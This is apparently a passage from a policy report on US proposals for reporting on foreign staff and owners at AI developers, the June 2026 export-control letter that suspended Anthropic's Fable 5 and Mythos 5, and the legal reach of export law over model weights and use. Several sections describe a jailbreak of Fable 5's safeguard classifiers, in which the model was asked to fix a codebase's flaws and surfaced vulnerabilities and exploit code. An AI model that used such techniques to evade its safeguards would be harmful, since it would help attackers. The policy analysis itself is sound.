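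In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review whether the most capable models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The bill grew out of a framework that four of the senators had published that April. The framework proposed that companies selling or renting large amounts of computing hardware should report big purchases and vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons". Here again, the reporting would have come mainly from suppliers of computing power and covered foreign persons mainly as customers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

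### The bills of 2026

The most detailed of the new bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte. It defines a frontier model by the familiar figure of 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one is a "large frontier developer" if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large frontier developers would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department before building or running a frontier model.

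In the statement, a privately held developer would name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. This covers owners of every nationality, but the bill does not require the developer to state their nationalities, so officials would have to find those out themselves. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A private company would therefore have to name a foreign state fund that owned a fifth of its shares, but a listed company would not, although securities law already requires most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company to disclose their stakes.

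The bill also provides for a public list of developers that have filed. It excludes contact details from publication but does not make clear whether the owners' names would be public.

Separately, any frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to model weights. Neither set of duties covers foreign employees or foreign users. An employee of any nationality can handle the weights without creating an incident if the company has authorised them to do so.

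Foreign staff could still lose access under another part of the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", including people who use the model inside the company, and nationality could be such a category. The Secretary could issue an order only if there were a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A first order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing.

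The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers. Those developers would report certain events within seven days, including theft of model weights, attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success, and signs that a model is evading human control. They would also report near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm. Each report would name any known or suspected attacker, so a foreign person could appear in it as a suspect. The bill would not require developers to report staff, users or owners just for being foreign.

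To encourage companies to be candid, Moran's bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and would bar agencies from using the information to regulate that company. Agencies could still share the information with intelligence agencies and the police, and could act on it to prevent a threat to national security.

Senator Mark Warner announced a package on 21 July covering security, data centres, jobs and competition. Senator Warner's office (2026) presented its security legislation as a way to protect American AI from "foreign adversaries and malicious actors". The main bill for developers is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, including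 the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer advice but not block the release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep a public registry of frontier models.

None of the duties the law firm describes concerns foreign staff, users or owners. The same is true of Warner's companion bill on data centres, which would apply to any facility with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. Operators would disclose their water use, electricity contracts and backup generators. The firm's list of disclosures does not include who rents the machines, which the 2024 cloud proposal was meant to reveal.

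The proposal closest to requiring reports on foreign-linked employees is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. It would give companies that supply frontier models to the Department of Defense 72 hours to report an attempt by a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, to obtain sensitive information or intellectual property related to an AI system. The bill expressly includes attempts through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations". The reports would go to a senior Pentagon official and on to the NSA and Cyber Command, among others.

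That duty depends on what someone has tried to do, so a company would not have to report an engineer merely for having a cousin in a Chinese ministry. Companies might still report such people out of caution, because the bill does not define "foreign adversary" and 72 hours is a short time to tell an odd friendship from a recruitment.

The table compares the proposals. None of the bills has become law, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form by then.

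| Proposal | Who reports, to whom | Trigger and deadline | Largest penalty | Foreign persons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rule, January 2024 | Cloud providers, to Commerce | Large training run for a foreign customer: 15 days | Civil: $250,000 or twice the deal. Criminal: $1 million, 20 years | Customers and their owners |
| Developer survey, September 2024 | Developers and owners of large clusters, to BIS | Planned run above 10^26 operations: quarterly | $10,000 or one year in prison | None named |
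| FRONTIER Act, ownership | Large developers, to Commerce | Before building or running a frontier model, then yearly | $10,000 a day | Owners of any nationality |
| FRONTIER Act, incidents | Frontier developers, to Commerce | Unauthorised access to weights and other incidents: 72 hours | $1 million a day | None named |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Designated developers, to Commerce | Theft of weights and other events: 7 days | $2 million a day | Suspected attackers |
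| Secure AI Development Act | Developers, to the NSA and NIST | New model: NSA access 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day for refusing NSA access | None in the law firm's account |
| Military AI Act | Defence AI contractors, to the Pentagon | Attempt by a foreign adversary: 72 hours | No fine in the reporting section | People acting for a foreign adversary, including insiders |

All four bills date from before OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September, and they would have done little about cases of that kind. The two House bills mostly cover model weights and behaviour. Ding took chip and supercomputer designs, and the device at OpenAI recorded conversation, so neither event would clearly have been reportable under them. Gillibrand's bill covers intellectual property and might have applied to Ding's copying, if Google had held a qualifying defence contract and had reason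 to think he was acting for China. It would apply to the OpenAI case only if Saudi Arabia counted as a foreign adversary, and Saudi Arabia is not on the list of adversaries that the Commerce Department uses for its technology rules.

Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the Commerce Department could raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, as the research organisation Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, in two years a model well below the threshold could be as capable as one that just crosses it today.

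### Does any rule in force cover foreign staff?

As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require AI developers to report their foreign staff to the government. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law, would not add such a requirement. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain serious safety incidents, but it does not require them to submit lists of employees.

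The government already has the names of many foreign employees. A company that sponsors an engineer for a common skilled-worker visa such as the H-1B tells the immigration service who the person is and what the job involves. On the same form, it certifies whether it needs an export licence to show that person controlled technology. If it applies for that licence, known as a deemed-export licence, it also submits the person's résumé. These records have gaps because some foreign employees have work permits that no employer sponsored. They also go out of date, because someone hired to improve a search engine may be working on an unreleased model two years later. A new rule on staff would therefore mostly add information about which foreign employees can access which models, code and weights, and much less about who they are.

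### The case for reporting

When officials are wrong, reporting harms people less than the alternatives. An engineer who is mistakenly refused a licence loses a project and perhaps a job, whereas one who is mistakenly suspected because of a report can keep working while officials make enquiries and drop the matter. Because so little is known about how common insider theft is, there is a good case for collecting information before excluding anyone.

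A duty to report also counters the temptation for companies to keep incidents quiet. A company that catches an employee copying files may prefer to dismiss the person and avoid publicity, leaving its competitors unaware of the incident. An office that received reports from every developer could notice patterns that no single company can see, such as three companies turning away the same applicant under different names, or one foreign start-up approaching engineers at all of them.

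For cloud computing, there is also a practical argument for keeping records. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that hackers can leave a rented server and destroy the evidence before investigators obtain a legal order. Records that the provider already holds would still be available.

### The objections

Critics can reply that governments usually find further uses for a list of foreigners. In 2002 the US government began requiring men from 25 mostly Muslim countries to register with immigration officials. More than 80,000 registered inside the country, and the authorities started deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them, who were easy to find because they had come forward as required. A register of foreign staff at AI companies, sorted by nationality and level of access, would make a later ban easy to carry out because officials could use it to identify whom to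 exclude.

The proposals give this worry some support. Besides requiring reports, the 2024 cloud rule would have let the department forbid providers from opening or keeping accounts for customers in a whole country if enough people there used American servers for attacks. The department would first have had to investigate, consult other agencies and publish its reasons, and each restriction would have lasted a year unless renewed. A future government could write a rule without these safeguards and still use the information already collected.

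A register would also attract spies. In 2015 the federal personnel agency disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A register of which Chinese or Iranian citizens can access an unreleased model would be even more convenient for an intelligence service, because it would list people to pressure. Warner's bill raises a similar problem with weights, since each copy a developer gives the government is another copy that spies could steal.

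The government would also need people to read the reports. The Treasury unit that receives suspicious-activity reports has only a few hundred employees, and it says American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks file so many partly because the law punishes them for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much. AI companies facing fines of $1 million or $2 million a day would have the same incentive.

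Some of the companies and groups that commented on the 2021 order doubted that identity rules would work, because skilled hackers know how to get past verification. Others warned that the power to restrict accounts would push foreign customers towards providers based elsewhere. Most expected substantial costs. Some commenters were firms that would have had to pay those costs, but this does not weaken the point about evasion, since a front company for a foreign army would give plausible false answers on a form that honest companies would fill in correctly.

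How much these objections matter depends on the kind of report. Very few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so a handful of officials could read every report on these runs, and the reports contain little information about individual employees. Incident reports are also fairly easy to defend if companies have to report only what someone has done or tried to do. They would be more useful if they covered stolen research as well as stolen weights.

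A standing list of foreign staff is much harder to justify. It would duplicate immigration records and be dangerous if it leaked. If it followed the export-law definition of a foreign person, it would also omit the green-card holders and citizens who appear in the espionage cases. It would add a record of who can access what, but a company needs that record for its own security anyway. Investigators with a specific suspicion could ask a court to order the company to produce it, so the government would not need to keep a copy on everyone.

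## What happened when the US barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models?

In a letter dated 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement took effect at once and lasted 18 days. It went much further than the reporting rules proposed since 2021, most of which were still drafts.

### Before the letter

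Officials had already suggested barring foreign staff from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June, according to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as relayed by Just Security. No draft of such a ban appears to be public, so it is hard to say how seriously the administration took the idea.

The order set up a voluntary scheme instead. Developers could show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before releasing it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted that the order gave the government no way to stop a release. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum a few days later directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies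 to help willing AI companies protect their best models, including by vetting staff.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government when the June order came. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which stopped contractors from using its AI on military work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which made it easy to suspect that it was a punishment.

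Anthropic had held back an earlier version of Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June. They got it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defenders. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking and pass them to an older model. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who says Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval.

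### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to hear of it, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick said the problem needed a fast solution and a letter was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays a New York Times report, says the company had less than 90 minutes to take the models down.

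The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence to give access to a Canadian employee in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Toronto. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

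Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "foreign national", which is wider than the letter's "foreign person". Under the letter's term, an Anthropic engineer with a green card could have kept using the models. The phrase "any destination worldwide" appears to reach further than both terms, since it would cover an American citizen who opened Fable 5 on a laptop in Paris.

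Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it soon switched both models off for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. Axios reports that Amodei called him that night after realising that the letter effectively required this, and that Lutnick said it was the goal. If that account is right, officials cared less about nationality than the letter suggests and wanted the models off the market. The executive order signed ten days earlier gave them no power to remove them. Export law was a quick substitute, but it works by restricting foreign countries and foreign persons. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in The Irish Times, called export control "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do", because it also kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence.

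### How serious was the flaw?

In his letter, Lutnick gave one reason for the order, according to Reuters: military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain what had led officials to think so.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller public account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. By his account, the export control was a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An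 official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention.

Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases.

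Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported tests in which three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5: Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The post also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic had left out on 12 June. Every other model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration.

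The government appears to have published nothing comparable. If Anthropic's results are right, keeping Fable 5 from a Chinese intelligence officer because of this technique achieved very little, since the officer could get the same help from Kimi. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A more skilled user might have taken the technique further, and that possibility may have been what worried officials.

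More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. NDTV later reported more than 150 signers. According to Axios, they wrote that other leading models had the same weakness.

It remains unclear whether Anthropic refused to act. The company does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model in either of its posts. Reuters' source close to the company said the administration had contacted Anthropic on the Friday. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a day to respond before the letter arrived. But The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites an earlier Axios report that the administration had asked the company to hold back the release and that the company had declined.

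### Customers, allies and foreign staff

Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though many of them could still use its older models. A legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. The timing was poor for Anthropic, which had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and was last valued at more than $900 billion.

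Cyber defenders lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to find weaknesses before attackers did. The executives who signed the open letter argued that the order could therefore help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Telecom Live's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*. While the models were unavailable, a defender at an American power company was as badly off as one in Germany, but foreign defenders had to wait longer to regain access.

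Allied governments had no part in the dispute and no warning of it. The European Commission said that the models offered significant benefits, including for cyber defence, but raised serious security concerns. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, foreign leaders at the G7 summit in France that month reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would guarantee them access to advanced models. The State of AI relays reports that governments and companies abroad renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on systems that another country can switch off. The order gave allies a practical reason to worry about choosing American models, however good they were.

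The order caused confusion inside Anthropic. NDTV says that managers first told some workers that foreign companies could gain access to the models, while others later heard that researchers had found a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of the staff are foreign nationals. Albergotti expected other companies to face the same restrictions if the directive was real policy and not political retribution.

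Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. In its account of the repair, Anthropic does not say how many people it locked out or whether their absence caused delay. It finished a new classifier in just over two weeks, so the damage to the repair work cannot have been very large. The effect on people deciding whether to take or keep a job in the United States could be greater, but such a short episode gives little evidence of it.

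Competitors were worried too. According to The State of AI's summary of The Information's reporting, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said OpenAI was still working out what the action meant for the rest of the industry.

### How the controls came off

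Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour with government specialists. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. But the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, said Anthropic's changes were not good enough and prompted it to make more.

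On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organisations were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged.

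The table shows whether Anthropic needed a licence to give various people access inside the United States, based on the wording of the letters. In practice, Anthropic also kept Fable 5 unavailable to Americans until 1 July.

| Person in the United States | From 12 June, both models | From 26 June, Mythos 5 | From 26 June, Fable 5 | From 30 June, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder | No | No | No | No |
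| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Any other foreign person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For four days, our Canadian engineer could have used Mythos 5 at Anthropic without a licence but would have needed one for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Officials were more likely deciding which product could return to the market than judging the engineer. Mythos 5 was probably easier to approve because they could name every organisation that would receive it.

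Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, including for deemed exports. According to DW, his letter to the company said that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues report that the department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

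Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected earlier fixes, unless the agency thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this gap closed.

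None of these terms requires Anthropic to check its users' nationality or keep foreign employees away from a model. A better classifier and closer testing ended the dispute, and both apply to users of every nationality. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak too, and the letter, taken literally, would have left that person with access. This is a problem for the government's possible reply that foreign access was dangerous only while the jailbreak worked.

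Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but allies' access to Mythos 5 was still unsettled. Anthropic was coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, domestic and international, could have the model. On 3 July Axios described the timing for allied countries as uncertain. The licence requirement had ended by then, so access depended on informal approval.

### OpenAI's limited release

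The dispute began to affect OpenAI as it was about to release GPT-5.6. Babu, citing The Information, reported on 25 June that the administration had asked the company to stagger the release. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The next day OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and said it had told the government about their participation.

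There is no public report that OpenAI received an export-control letter. It agreed to a request, and the resulting limits applied to Americans and foreigners alike, so any company that was not among the partners had to wait. The government could therefore control who received a new model without asking about anyone's nationality, but it had to approve customers one by one. That is practical for a preview but hardly practical for a public product.

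OpenAI went along with this but objected to making it permanent. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it said that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Anthropic had taken a similar position on 12 June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process with technical standards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would give officials and companies a firmer basis for settling future disputes.

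### Kessler's testimony

In July the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS. He said the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal agreement.

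The Commerce Department could impose the licence requirement on every foreign person in the world by itself, even though other departments could have examined the case if Anthropic had applied for a licence for one Canadian engineer. Officials from several agencies then took part in the talks about ending the requirement, and Axios reports that agency heads gradually approved the changes. In an earlier review, other departments might have raised the problem of allied cyber defenders losing access, but the review would also have taken time, which matters if a threat is real.

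Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

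Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

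Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera suggests how the administration now sees the June letter. Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. That gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, so the scheme is less voluntary than the order's text implies.

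The administration's relations with Anthropic improved over the summer. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said on 2 September that "they've done what we asked" and that the administration now trusted the company. No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026, but BIS sends such letters privately. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text four days later, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* records. A company that received a narrower letter, covering only a few foreign employees, could comply without its customers noticing.

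## Does existing export law reach a model's users and a company's own staff?

Existing export law fairly clearly covers sending model weights abroad, and it probably covers some of a model's answers. It probably does not cover ordinary use of a model that stays on the company's servers. But the June letter treated any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as an export. No court appears to have ruled on whether the law allows that.

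### The two grounds in the letter

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

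Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS can use it for items not on the control list. Mayer Brown also thinks the finding of risk had some factual basis, given reports of how the models could help a hacker.

The difficulty is the letter's scope. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS normally writes such letters about particular buyers, for example to tell a chip company that it needs a licence to supply one Chinese firm. Lutnick applied a provision about the intelligence services of a few countries to every foreign person. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (18 June 2026) says the action appears to be "a significant new application" of export powers.

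The government could reply that a licence requirement limited to China would have been useless because Anthropic had no way to tell Chinese intelligence officers from other users. This argument has some merit, but few online services know their users' nationality. The same reasoning would therefore justify a worldwide licence requirement for most of them, and the provision's list of countries would serve no purpose.

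The emerging-technology ground has a procedural problem. Congress granted the power for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In 2018, BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but that request was not a finding about any model. S&P Global reported that the June action had no interagency review. A court could reasonably ask when the government had identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology, and who had taken part.

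Another provision, section 744.6 of the EAR, would have addressed the stated concern better. It restricts what US persons may do to support military-intelligence users in the listed countries, and it covers services as well as goods. To apply it, BIS would not have had to show that using a model is an export, but it would have given BIS no reason to exclude a Canadian.

### Are weights controlled?

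Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because anyone who sends them abroad is exporting the model itself. It is slightly harder to say whether giving them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco is a deemed export. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, and weights resemble object code in that nobody can read them as instructions. Harvard Law Review nevertheless concludes that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, since the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model.

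BIS took the same view in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists the new control-list entry for weights as 4E091, in which the E stands for technology (software entries have a D). The entry covered closed, or unpublished, weights, and the Japanese company TIMEWELL puts its threshold at about 10^26 training operations. Once BIS classifies weights as technology, giving a copy to a foreign employee falls under the ordinary deemed-export rule unless BIS makes an exception. Rozenshtein points out that such a control mainly affects staff, because users never receive the weights.

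No company ever had to apply for a licence under that entry. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was dropping the rule. BIS did not enforce the rule after that, but it stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) formally repealed it. Because of the 2025 announcement, some accounts say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that year, and Rozenshtein dates the repeal even earlier, to Trump's return to office.

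The entry for closed weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not use it. Using it would have required him to revive a rule that his own department had said "would have stifled American innovation".

Weights no longer have their own entry. But unpublished weights held in the United States remain subject to the EAR, so BIS could still write to a company and require it to get a licence before sending them to a particular recipient. Such a letter would have a much firmer legal basis than the one in June.

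### Is remote use an export?

Mayer Brown says the letter was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify that item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm notes that the wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone had such AI models in mind.

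A controlled model is exported only when someone sends or takes it out of the United States, or releases it to a foreign person inside the country. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the model's weights, architecture and code stay where they were.

BIS has long said that this kind of use is not an export. In a January 2009 opinion, it concluded that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that a company runs on an American server for foreign users, provided the users cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. In a 2011 opinion, BIS found that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export merely because its own foreign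 technicians work on systems that hold customers' controlled data. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on them.

BIS can change its position, and an advisory opinion covers only the facts submitted to the agency. But in 2016 BIS wrote the same idea into a formal rule defining "release." According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that a quick glimpse of an item may not count as a release. "Potential access" alone does not count either, because a person learns nothing about technology they could look at but haven't.

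Distillation is probably the government's best argument for treating use as release. If a Chinese company can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then access gives away something close to the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be a cheaper way to copy a product. Still, distillation produces new weights and never reveals the old ones. It also takes a very large number of questions, so it doesn't show that one engineer asking one question would be receiving an export.

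BIS's conduct since June mostly fits the older view. Its November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will supply Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts supplying such companies above the threshold, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer. That comes close to controlling the rental itself, but the licence is still for the chips. The rule does not declare rental an export, and it does not cover people who merely use a model. According to Wiley, the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

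Sanctions law might not have served the government better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But unlike the EAR, the statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered filling the gap. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, would let the Commerce Department control remote access under ECRA, alongside exports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item in another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill itself requires no licences. The department would first have to write rules and notify certain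 committees, but would not need their approval.

The definition depends on the person's foreign status, whatever country they are in. A Canadian using a server in Oregon would be accessing it remotely whether they were in San Francisco or Toronto, but apparently not if they were at a keyboard inside the Oregon data centre.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Four senators from both parties had already introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Senate does not appear to have voted on either bill by early December. That month, Senator Jim Banks said the annual defence bill contained export-control legislation from Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton, two of those four senators, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says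 US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It is unclear whether that legislation covers remote access.

The bill is only weak evidence against the June letter. Critics of the letter argue that the House would not have needed to pass the bill if BIS could already control remote use, and one of the bill's sponsors seems to agree. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, states that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". But courts give limited weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier statute, and legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt. BIS's opinions and its 2016 rule are better evidence.

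### Can an answer be an export?

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, focuses on what a model writes rather than on the model itself. The EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what it enables somebody to build or do, so a missile-guidance schematic is controlled whether a model or an engineer produced it. If a model shows that schematic to a foreign person, that is a release of controlled information, even if the model itself is not controlled.

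They argue that the AI company is the exporter. The user receives the export and so cannot be the exporter, while the company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable without having intended or known about the violation. A user's jailbreak would therefore not automatically excuse the company.

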